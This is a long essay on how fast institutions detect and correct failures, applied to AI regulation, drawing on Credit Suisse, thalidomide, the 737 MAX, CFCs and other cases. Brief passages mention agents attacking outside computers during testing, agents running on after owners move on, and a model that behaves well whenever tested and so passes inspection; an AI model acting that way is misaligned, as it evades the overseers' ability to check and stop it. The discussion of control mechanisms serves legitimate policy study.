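These numbers are old for such a fast-moving subject. The figure of 700 million weekly users from Bengio and colleagues is more recent, but it doesn't show what people were doing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that surveys of adults leave out much of the heaviest use, such as company software that sends requests to a model all day without anyone opening a chatbot. But the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the dangers of AI, concedes that economic growth in 2026 had so far been average and US unemployment was below 5%.

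*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed. Fast uptake of AI suggests that the old barriers to adoption have weakened, but the lack of any effect on the whole economy could mean that companies are integrating AI slowly, or that they are at the start of a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates while firms reorganize, then rises. It may take years to find out which, and a regulator worried about a faulty model can't wait that long.

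### When many users share one model

Suppose 10 of a country's 100 benefits agencies use software to decide claims, and each program has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the programs fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten run on the same model and the fault lies in the model, the chance is 5%. In both cases, adoption is 10% and the expected number of failures averages one agency every two years, but only the shared model creates a realistic chance of all ten failing at once.

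Slow adoption also protects an agency only until it adopts a system. It may spend five years testing and installing one, and the supplier can then change the underlying model overnight. In July 2025, an untested update to Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post graphic sexual threats for hours. According to AI Futures Project, the company took Grok down briefly, and millions of people went on using it to look up facts after it returned. Barriers to adoption could not have protected these users, because they had already adopted Grok.

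However, a shared model can be quicker to fix. One company withdrew Grok within hours, whereas officials would have to trace and repair ten unrelated programs one by one. So sharing probably makes failures larger but shorter, as long as somebody controls the model. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

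Narayanan and Kapoor know about this danger. They recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and they imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They propose more competition, so that fewer people depend on the same model. That's sensible, but they effectively concede that slow adoption is not enough by itself.

### Resilience

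Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, which means preparing for failures so that they do less damage. They take the idea from Marchant, who named the pacing problem, and his co-author Stevens. Governments can analyze risks or take precautions before people use a technology, but its risks are hard to establish that early. They can hold companies liable after harm occurs, but victims may be unable to prove what caused it. Resilience combines the two approaches. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems, a duty to report adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want engineers to build software that returns to a safe state when it malfunctions.

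This brings them quite close to Harari. In their later guide, they say that powerful technologies have social effects nobody can predict, and that institutions will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts". For example, most observers did not expect AI companions to become so common. They disagree with Harari mainly about how much time institutions will have to react. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) is less reassuring and calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

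Attackers are a harder problem for this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organizational adoption. Defenders usually have to wait for it. The essay calls for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, where adoption tends to be slow, so a criminal could be using a new model years before a hospital does.

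Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have coped with a similar problem before. Automated tools have found security flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and because the tools were freely available, defenders used them too. But for a short period in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

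Governments have also done little to prepare. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference described preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track", with work still to do. By May 2026, he and Kapoor found the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. They blamed vetoes and procedures accumulated over decades. Amodei's slowdown faced the same difficulty, because extra time helps only if institutions use it.

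The argument has two other weak points. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks arise mainly during deployment and much less during development, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked outside computers in July 2026. They also accept, in a footnote to the guide, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which Amodei believes has begun. In the main text they argue that the bottlenecks outside the technology would remain even then. AI Futures Project expects a sufficiently capable system to get around some of those, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, though nobody has yet seen a system do that.

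### The law that already exists

Counting only AI statutes understates how much law applies to algorithmic systems. A benefits agency that refuses valid claims breaks the law that entitles people to support, whether a clerk or a program made the decision. The law on negligence, fraud, discrimination and product safety applies to new tools in much the same way.

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses identified four problems that technical change can create for the law. New activities may need their own rules, it may be unclear how old rules apply, old rules may cover too much or too little, or they may have become obsolete. A technology that causes none of these problems needs no new statute, however novel it is. The benefits program might raise only the second problem, such as uncertainty about whether software counts as a "product" when a claimant sues the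 contractor.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute makes a similar argument in The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* (2025). By one count, state legislatures considered 636 AI bills in 2024, and another 444 were pending before the end of January 2025. Rinehart thinks legislators would do better to fill gaps in existing laws. He points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and to federal cases against Meta and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which in his view confirmed that discrimination law covers algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not AI is used.

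Existing legal powers mostly shorten the time to decide, because an official who has them needn't wait for a legislature. She still has to notice the failure and find staff to pursue it. Long doubts that enforcement agencies have the capacity for all the cases AI will bring. The problem is older than AI. Adam Thierer, in The Bridge (2018), quotes a US drug regulator who could not go after hundreds of rogue stem cell clinics at once. AI systems can be harder to find than clinics, which have street addresses.

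Private lawsuits need a victim who can show what harmed her. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, the harm is relatively easy to attribute to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. But researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI products to resemble cars and others social media. General law should work well enough for the first group, but Harari's main example belongs to the second.

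### When delay helps

Thierer suggests that supporters of innovation may see the pacing problem as more of a "pacing benefit", because slow governments can't hold back inventions that improve people's lives. One of his examples is the US Justice Department's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. He says the case dragged on until competition from Firefox and Chrome had made it moot. But the two sides settled in 2001, before Firefox came out in 2004 and Chrome in 2008. The settlement also restricted how Microsoft could treat its rivals, so the case may have helped those browsers.

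Encryption is a better example. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that developers give officials a built-in way to read private messages, arguing that criminals would otherwise escape the law. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount. The early rules could have done a lot of damage if they had lasted.

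Rinehart uses the financial idea of a real option to explain the value of waiting. A real option gives a company the right to invest later without obliging it to, which is valuable because the company may learn more in the meantime. Regulators who wait keep a similar option to choose a better rule.

A simple model shows when that is worth the wait. Suppose a regulator can impose a rule now that has a probability *q* of fixing a fault, or can wait *W* years and then certainly choose the right one. If the early rule turns out to be wrong, it takes *L* years to replace. The expected duration of the harm is

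act now: (1 − q) × L

wait: W

If a new rule has an even chance of working, waiting would delay it by one year, and a bad rule takes five years to replace, then acting now leads to 2.5 years of harm on average, compared with one year for waiting. If legislators can replace a bad rule within a year, the average harm from acting now falls to half a year. So the case for delay rests largely on how hard it is to get rid of a bad law. A statute that expired after a year unless legislators renewed it would remove much of the reason to wait.

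The model leaves out the harm of obeying a bad rule, which is a point in Rinehart's favor. But it assumes that waiting a year always reveals the right answer and that the regulator can still impose it by then. The second assumption may not hold once the benefits agency has dismissed its caseworkers.

Thierer accepts that some technologies could do serious harm, so he wants governments to keep overseeing them. He prefers "soft law", such as industry standards, best practices and agency guidance. In the model, soft law makes *L* smaller, because an agency can usually revise its guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It may also make *q* smaller, because companies are often free to ignore it.

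## The case that power, not speed, decides whether failures are corrected

Companies can ignore soft law when nobody has the power to enforce it, or when those who have the power don't use it. Some writers think this also explains why most failures last so long, even under strict laws. In their view, a failure is often known to people who can't stop it, while those with the power to act are often unwilling.

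Asking what happened after somebody understood the failure helps to compare this explanation with the one from speed. Suppose the benefits program refuses valid claims for three years. If nobody works out the payslip rule until the last month, the agency needed to detect the failure sooner. If a caseworker explained the rule in a memo in the first month, faster detection could have saved at most one month out of 36. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, looks more like the second case, because anyone with a calculator could check the method.

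### How knowledge fails to lead to action

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the people with enough expertise to supervise an AI company have often worked for one, or will. An examiner who hopes to join the company has a reason to avoid antagonizing it. The regulator may also let a company check its own product, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing's 737 MAX, the aircraft in two crashes that killed 346 people.

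A company can also accept outside supervision and then weaken it through its terms. It might add exceptions to the supervisor's access until they cover everything important, or define the grounds for stopping a system so narrowly that they are never met. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

Secrecy causes delay even when the legal case for it is weak. If the contractor calls the benefits formula a trade secret, the program keeps refusing claims while the lawyers argue, so the contractor gains time even if it loses. The agency may not object strongly, since officials who never saw the formula can say they didn't know about the fault.

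Checkers often depend on the organization they check. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and neither firm survived. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check the software that astronauts' lives depend on.

A regulator's small budget can protect companies even if no one intends it to. An agency with five investigators can pursue only a few cases, and a company with fifty lawyers can prolong each one. Companies then learn that most violations will go unpunished.

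Finally, officials may have the authority to act and never use it. Regulators usually start with a question or a warning and move to an order only if the company doesn't respond. But a warning has little force if the company knows no order will follow.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two large international banks until March 2023, when its rival UBS agreed to an emergency takeover. Rosenbacke and colleagues use it as a warning about unused authority. They say the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

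The supervisor's own account, FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), supports most of this and shows that FINMA did not lack warning signs. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. From 2012 it also opened 43 preliminary investigations, issued 9 reprimands and completed 14 enforcement proceedings. In 2020 it gave the bank its worst risk rating.

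FINMA did lack the power to impose fines or routinely publish its enforcement proceedings, and Switzerland had no "senior managers regime", a set of rules that makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a bank. FINMA had about 58 full-time staff for both large banks, while Credit Suisse alone had roughly 50,000 employees. An outside firm, hired by the bank subject to FINMA's approval, carried out the regulatory audits. The International Monetary Fund had recommended that FINMA consider hiring the auditors directly.

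FINMA was also lenient with the powers it had. At the end of 2020 it raised the bank's target for Tier 1 capital, the money that absorbs losses first, from 14.3% to 18.2% of risk-weighted assets. But the target was not a strict limit, and FINMA accepted shortfalls that the bank could not control. In April 2022 it told the bank to draw up emergency measures. The bank responded partly by asking for lighter rules, and in July FINMA told it that its measures were still inadequate. Rumors on social media set off a run in October, and by the end of the year clients had withdrawn CHF 138 billion of about CHF 370 billion in deposits.

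FINMA came close to using its strongest power against Credit Suisse. On March 19, 2023, an order to restructure the bank was ready for signature. It would have wiped out the shareholders, raised the group's capital by about CHF 73 billion and replaced the chair. The authorities preferred a takeover by UBS because nobody had ever restructured a global bank of this importance, and a failed attempt would have left only bankruptcy. That was probably sensible that weekend. But Credit Suisse's managers could have guessed much earlier that FINMA would hesitate to take such a risk, which would have made FINMA's warnings easier to resist.

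A parliamentary inquiry produced the most damaging evidence against FINMA. In 2017 the supervisor had relaxed Credit Suisse's capital requirements through a concession known as the "regulatory filter". According to Swissinfo, the lawmakers found the concession legal but "inappropriate", because it let the bank look adequately capitalized until the end. *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* adds that without it the bank would have breached its minimum requirements in 2022. Under Swiss law, FINMA may restructure a bank that still can't meet its capital requirements after a deadline, so the concession may have delayed FINMA's right to step in. FINMA (2024) later said it understood the criticism of how it had implemented the filter.

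The inquiry still put the main blame on the bank's leaders, who had "defied numerous interventions". According to the Swiss Parliament's press release (2024), the committee found no misconduct by the authorities that caused the crisis. In The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023), Thomas Hirschi, who headed FINMA's banks division, says that FINMA had intervened early and that preventing a collapse is not a supervisor's job. Clients did keep their deposits, but FINMA did not get the bank to correct its failures.

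Speed mattered too, because digital communication helped clients withdraw their money quickly. But more than two years passed between the worst rating and the takeover, so faster detection alone would hardly have saved the bank. Stronger powers might not have saved it either, since its managers had already resisted many demands.

### A named person with something to lose

Rosenbacke and colleagues think AI companies are repeating this mistake. They say that people give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody can say no. In their definition, control requires somebody who can detect serious problems, challenge decisions, stop a system and undo its effects, and who would lose something by failing to act. At present the companies build the systems and decide when to use them, while outside evaluators can inspect and warn but can't stop anything. Anthropic's plan to admit evaluators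 would give them access, but a bank supervisor also has funding that the bank doesn't control and the power to impose increasingly severe measures.

The condition about having something to lose is easiest to see from the position of an official who suspects that the benefits program is faulty. If she suspends it, she faces a personal cost *C*, such as trouble with the minister. If she lets it run, there is a probability *p* that somebody will later blame her, at a cost *B*. If she considers only her own interests, she suspends the program when

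p × B > C

Suppose an official expects trouble with the minister if she acts, and considers that as bad as losing three months' salary. If she waits, she has a 10% chance of being blamed, which she considers as bad as losing 24 months' salary. Her expected loss from waiting is 2.4 months' salary, less than the three months' from acting, so she waits. The number of families without money doesn't affect her decision.

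If she is on record as the person who kept the program running, the chance of blame might rise to 30%. The expected cost of waiting is then 7.2 months' salary, so she suspends the program. Protecting people who object has a similar effect because it lowers *C*. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it.

An AI agent may also keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner and an expiry date. The expiry date helps when an official is unwilling to stop an agent, because the agent will stop unless the official acts to keep it running.

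Too much blame also does harm. If *B* is very large, the official will suspend sound programs on slight suspicion, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The paper proposes judging her by whether she considered the evidence and answered warnings, not by how things turned out. That would help, though investigators who know the outcome may find it hard to ignore.

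The evidence for the proposal is fairly thin. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, from the referee to the jury, but a list of examples can't show how often such mechanisms fail, and the paper calls them "principles, not proof". Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

### American agencies

Karen Kornbluh, who writes the newsletter *AI Accountability Project*, is more concerned with the power of governments. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), she argues that Congress relied too much on vague laws that expert agencies had to interpret. She says industry capture and slow procedures were already weakening those agencies before the Supreme Court weakened them further.

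She puts the budget of the US government's AI testing center at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. The drug regulators also have more authority, because a company generally can't sell a new drug without their approval, whereas the center's tests are voluntary. With ten times its budget, the center could run more tests, but it still couldn't block a model.

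Her account of the Court is broadly right, though the rulings are narrower than her summary. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to two to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. According to SCOTUSblog, courts must now decide for themselves the limits of an agency's authority and may not defer to the agency "simply because a statute is ambiguous". The ruling weakens the argument that existing law covers most of what AI does. If an agency decides that an old product safety law applies to AI agents, a company now has a better chance of persuading a judge otherwise, and more reason to sue as a way to cause delay.

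In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority ruled that the President may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, overruling what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the majority left the Federal Reserve's status open, and that in a separate ruling the same day the Court did not let the President fire a Fed governor. But the majority's reasoning in *Slaughter* covers any official under the President's "general administrative control", so Kornbluh can fairly say it reaches the heads of most independent agencies.

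The majority defended the ruling on grounds of accountability. If the President can remove an official, voters know whom to blame for what the official does. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a name attached to each decision, but they want supervisors to be independent as well. The ruling gives an AI company a reason to lobby the President to fire a commissioner who investigates it. But a President who wanted strict oversight could also use this power to remove commissioners who were too close to the industry.

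The testing center belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head the President could already dismiss before the ruling, so the ruling does not explain why the center is weak. The ruling matters more for Kornbluh's remedy, which includes a new expert agency. She wants Congress to give that agency specific duties and deadlines, with default rules that take effect if it misses a deadline. That would make it harder for unwilling officials to block a rule by doing nothing, although somebody would still have to enforce the rule.

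### Failures that nobody can see

Power is of little use against a failure that nobody has noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a named person can't stop a failure she can't see. OpenAI's engineers had full access but still took two months to understand the traffic from the company's own agents. FINMA could demand almost any document from Credit Suisse, but it admits that its main risk analysis gave too little weight to management's misjudgments and tested too few scenarios.

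They reply that an authority can sometimes hold back what it can't yet examine. Port authorities who couldn't tell whether a ship carried disease made it wait outside the harbor for forty days. By the same reasoning, nobody should let a system run faster than people can respond unless two people have agreed to it beforehand. Kornbluh would likewise make companies prove that a model meets safety standards before releasing it.

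This is a good reply when checkers lack time or access, but it is weaker when they have both and still miss the fault. Quarantine worked because infected sailors usually developed symptoms within forty days. An AI model that behaves well whenever someone tests it could pass an inspection of any length.

### Where the views divide

Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions:

- How quickly did institutions ever correct failures? If courts and inquiries always took years, slow responses to AI are nothing new, though they may now cost more.
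- Does anyone notice opaque failures? Harari's living institutions and Rosenbacke's named person both depend on it.
- What delays action once people know about a failure? It could be missing law, as Marchant fears, or the difficulty of tracing the cause, or officials who would rather not act.
- Can officials fix a stop in advance? Harari doubts that anyone can foresee how AI will fail, but a rule may only need to specify how much harm is too much.
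- Does general-purpose AI leave less time? Amodei expects danger within months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect most effects to take decades.
- Can institutions become faster? If they can't, the choice is between slower development and leaving some failures uncorrected.

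## How long self-correcting institutions took in the past

Harari trusts self-correcting institutions partly because of their history. *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a Philosophics critique of his book, argues that he overestimates how fast they work, since some of his own examples of scientific correction took decades. A rough check is to compare when the harm began, when somebody identified its cause, and when it stopped in cases from science, medicine, aviation, environmental policy and famine relief.

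### Science

A retraction is a journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. It is the easiest scientific correction to time because the paper and the notice are both dated. The average gap between them is almost 2.4 years, according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports an average of 918 days, or about 2.5 years, for 15,461 papers published between 2012 and 2021. At 50 wrong refusals a day, the benefits program would refuse about 43,800 valid claims in 2.4 years.

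The time between publication and retraction varies widely between publishers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found median gaps from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days at PLoS, which publishes open-access journals. A short gap doesn't prove vigilance, since IEEE's figure is probably due to bulk retractions of conference papers. A publisher can also appear to have few problems because it retracts very little. The computing society ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", and 98.3% of its 354 retractions relate to a single incident.

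Journals correct honest mistakes sooner than misconduct. In *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine*, the median time to retraction was 273 days for errors and 927 days for research misconduct. Authors will often help correct an honest mistake, but those accused of misconduct have strong reason to fight a retraction.

Wen (2026) explains in *NASEM Urges Academic Journals to Correct Errors Faster* that journals rarely disclose when they learned of a problem, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes before anyone notices it. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* provides some evidence from 40 papers that journals retracted after first publishing a correction or a notice of concern. The retraction typically came 8.9 months later. These may have been unusually hard cases, because journals retracted 847 others without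 any such notice.

Retraction may have sped up less than some figures suggest. In *Retractions in cancer research*, the average time from publication to retraction was almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for those from the next decade and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. But the survey's data ended around 2015, so it included a paper from 2010 only if it was retracted within about five years, which lowers the average for recent papers. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found no significant change since 2000, with medians between 16 and 21 months.

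Even a retraction may not stop the harm. *Continued use of retracted papers* examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical researchers cited a paper after its retraction, and the researchers acknowledged the retraction in only 5.4% of them.

#### Errors that nobody checks

Retraction statistics leave out wrong papers that nobody has challenged. Ioannidis (2012) draws on a calculation for psychology to argue, in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, that such papers may be the majority in some fields.

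Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their studies have a 35% chance of detecting a real effect, they find 35 of the true ones. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also appear true. So 45 of the 80 positive findings, or 56%, are wrong.

Replication could expose false findings, but a search of papers published since 1900 in the 100 most-cited psychology journals classed only 1.07% as replications, and fewer than half of those came from entirely different researchers. Ioannidis estimates that replication had corrected a false finding in at most 1% of cases, while 53% of findings were false and unchallenged. The 53% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that only one hypothesis in ten is true. If half were true, 12.5% of the positive findings would be wrong. His point that findings were rarely checked doesn't depend on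 that assumption.

Psychology has improved its methods more than it has corrected its old findings. In 2015 a large project failed to replicate about 60% of the findings it tested from leading journals. Many journals now require authors to state their hypotheses in advance and publish their data. But von Hippel reports in *When Does Science Self-Correct?* that seven years after the project, the findings that failed to replicate had lost little credibility. Vazire and Holcombe (2021) conclude that peer review and institutional committees have been inadequate. They would call a field self-correcting only if it shows visible signs of correction, such as open data and published criticism.

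In November 2026 the US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* proposed that journal editors assess a concern within 4 weeks, publish a notice or be close to a decision by 12 weeks, and resolve most cases within 25 weeks. These deadlines count only from when an editor learns of the concern, so they would not shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Wen reports that the committee therefore also wants journals to look for problems instead of waiting for complaints.

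Editors already struggle with the volume. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) describes an automated check of 2.5 million papers, which found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023 and one in 277 from early 2026.

The National Academies had to correct their own report before publishing it. Blizovsky (2026), in *The Academies in the US*, says the magazine *Science* found references that looked fabricated. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the cited works were genuine but some authors' first names were wrong. The Academies checked every citation and published five days late. Anyone could look up the references, and the Academies could fix the mistake without asking anyone else.

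### Medicines

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, in October 1957. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In November 1961 the pediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company that he suspected the drug was causing malformations. A newspaper reported this, and the company withdrew the drug in West Germany less than two weeks after his warning.

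Nearly all of the four years it took to correct the failure were therefore spent detecting it. Babies with such short limbs had been extremely rare, but the increase was hard to spot because West Germany had no central register of them, and hard to link to the drug because the mothers had taken it months before the birth. After Lenz made the connection, withdrawing the drug was an easy decision because other sedatives were available. Many families waited until the 1970s for compensation.

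Thalidomide harmed few American children because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of its safety. The malformations it caused were irreversible, so only a check before sale could fully protect children.

The painkiller Vioxx was sold for more than five years, nearly four of them after a large trial had linked it to heart attacks. It went on sale in the United States in May 1999. The trial, published in November 2000, found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found the same danger. An analysis in *The Lancet* later that year concluded that the risk had been clear by the end of 2000.

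Heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers, so no doctor could tell from a single patient that Vioxx had caused the heart attack. A tribunal reviewing one puzzling refusal from the benefits program would face the same difficulty.

Both drugs are famous because they went badly wrong. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *JAMA*, studied a fairer sample: all 222 new drugs that American regulators approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later received a safety communication or a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a label, or were withdrawn for safety reasons. The median time to the first such event was 4.2 years. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so for most of the rest the correction was better information. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* describes earlier research that found half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

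In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved on early evidence had later safety actions, the first after a median of 2.2 years. These drugs seem to do worse than those Downing and colleagues studied, but the count includes ordinary warnings added to the label, which Downing and colleagues left out. Only six of the 52 received a new boxed warning, and two left the market.

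These events are discovered through post-market surveillance, which means watching for harm after a product is approved or sold. A label change after four years can mean that surveillance worked, because a trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that harms one in 50,000.

### Aviation

Air crash investigators try to find the cause of an accident without assigning blame. International rules set out roughly this procedure:

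1. The country where the crash happened opens an inquiry. It notifies the countries responsible for the airline and for the aircraft's design, which may send representatives.
2. Investigators recover the wreckage and the flight recorders.
3. If they discover an urgent danger, they recommend action immediately.
4. They issue a preliminary report within 30 days.
5. They publish a final report with the causes and their recommendations, within a year if possible.
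6. The authorities that receive a recommendation reply within 90 days, saying what they will do or why they won't act.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. This separation lets the investigators criticize the regulator freely, though the regulator can also ignore them.

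Confidential incident reporting is meant to catch dangers before a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning had reached only United's pilots.

The FAA responded by funding a reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot describes what went wrong, analysts remove the names, and NASA alerts the industry to any hazard. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA is a good choice to run the system because it cannot punish pilots.

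Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, roughly a 39-fold improvement. Inquiries and reports don't explain all of it, since better engines, radar and training also contributed, but many of those advances came out of an inquiry.

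#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX carried its first passengers in May 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died.

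The early stages of correction were quick. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such an emergency. Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report within a month. American pilots used the NASA system to complain about the aircraft, and one called its manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient."

In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on March 13, 135 days after the first crash.

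The inquiry had found the dangerous software quickly, so a better inquiry would probably not have prevented the second crash. The FAA failed when it approved the design after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and again when it judged that new instructions to pilots would be enough.

### CFCs and leaded petrol

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Thirteen years later, in September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. The original treaty only required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs. After later amendments, those countries stopped nearly all production by 1996.

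The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans much sooner, in 1978. Manufacturers could fill the cans with another cheap gas or fit a pump. Refrigerators took longer, despite the same scientific warning, because they needed new chemicals. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980 and resumed it when regulation looked likely again.

In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the same thing, but software had flagged the low values as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them. The discovery made delaying action on CFCs much harder to defend, although the decisive measurements showing that CFCs were responsible didn't come until 1987.

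Leaded petrol took far longer to correct. Companies began selling it in the United States in February 1923, and lead soon killed workers who made the additive. In May 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned a government conference that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, which the industry largely funded for the next four decades.

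In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Other researchers had mistaken typical levels for natural ones because everyone they could test had been exposed. Unleaded petrol spread from 1975 mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet rules on other pollutants. Average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as the use of leaded petrol dropped. That made the link between petrol and blood lead very hard to dispute, and in 1985 regulators ordered a further 90% cut in the lead content of leaded petrol. The American ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

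The European Environment Agency collected 14 such histories in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). In the asbestos chapter, a British factory inspector warned of the danger in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. The agency chose cases in which governments had mostly acted late, so the cases can't show how late governments usually act. A second volume, published in 2013, examined the opposite mistake of acting on a false alarm. It classified only four of 88 supposed false alarms as real ones, but the 88 were critics' examples and not a random sample of warnings.

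### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report starvation, and elections give the government a reason to respond. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the authorities employed almost five million people at a time on public works so that they could buy food. In China, local officials exaggerated harvests from 1958, and no newspaper could contradict them. Tens of millions of people died over about three years.

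Sen's claim leaves open how quickly democracies respond. The famine in Bengal under British rule, which killed perhaps three million people, gives some idea of what the press can do. Mass deaths began in the first half of 1943, the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman* printed photographs of the victims in August, and the authorities organized large-scale relief that autumn.

Critics such as Olivier Rubin point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Sen's defenders may reply that too few died for a "substantial" famine or that the press was not free enough. But if they make these judgments only after each death toll is known, no famine could disprove Sen's claim.

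Sen himself identified the more serious limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was enough higher than China's to cause more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused in total. Chronic hunger kills people a few at a time, gets less front-page coverage than famine, and rarely leads to a minister losing his job.

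### What the quicker cases shared

Times in the table run from the first sale or the first passenger flight. "Warning" means the first prominent public or official warning that pointed to the cause.

| Case | Start | Warning | Stop | Correction time | Time after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, until the US grounding | May 2017 | November 2018 | March 2019 | 22 months | 4 months |
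| Thalidomide in West Germany | October 1957 | November 1961 | November 1961 | 4 years | Under 2 weeks |
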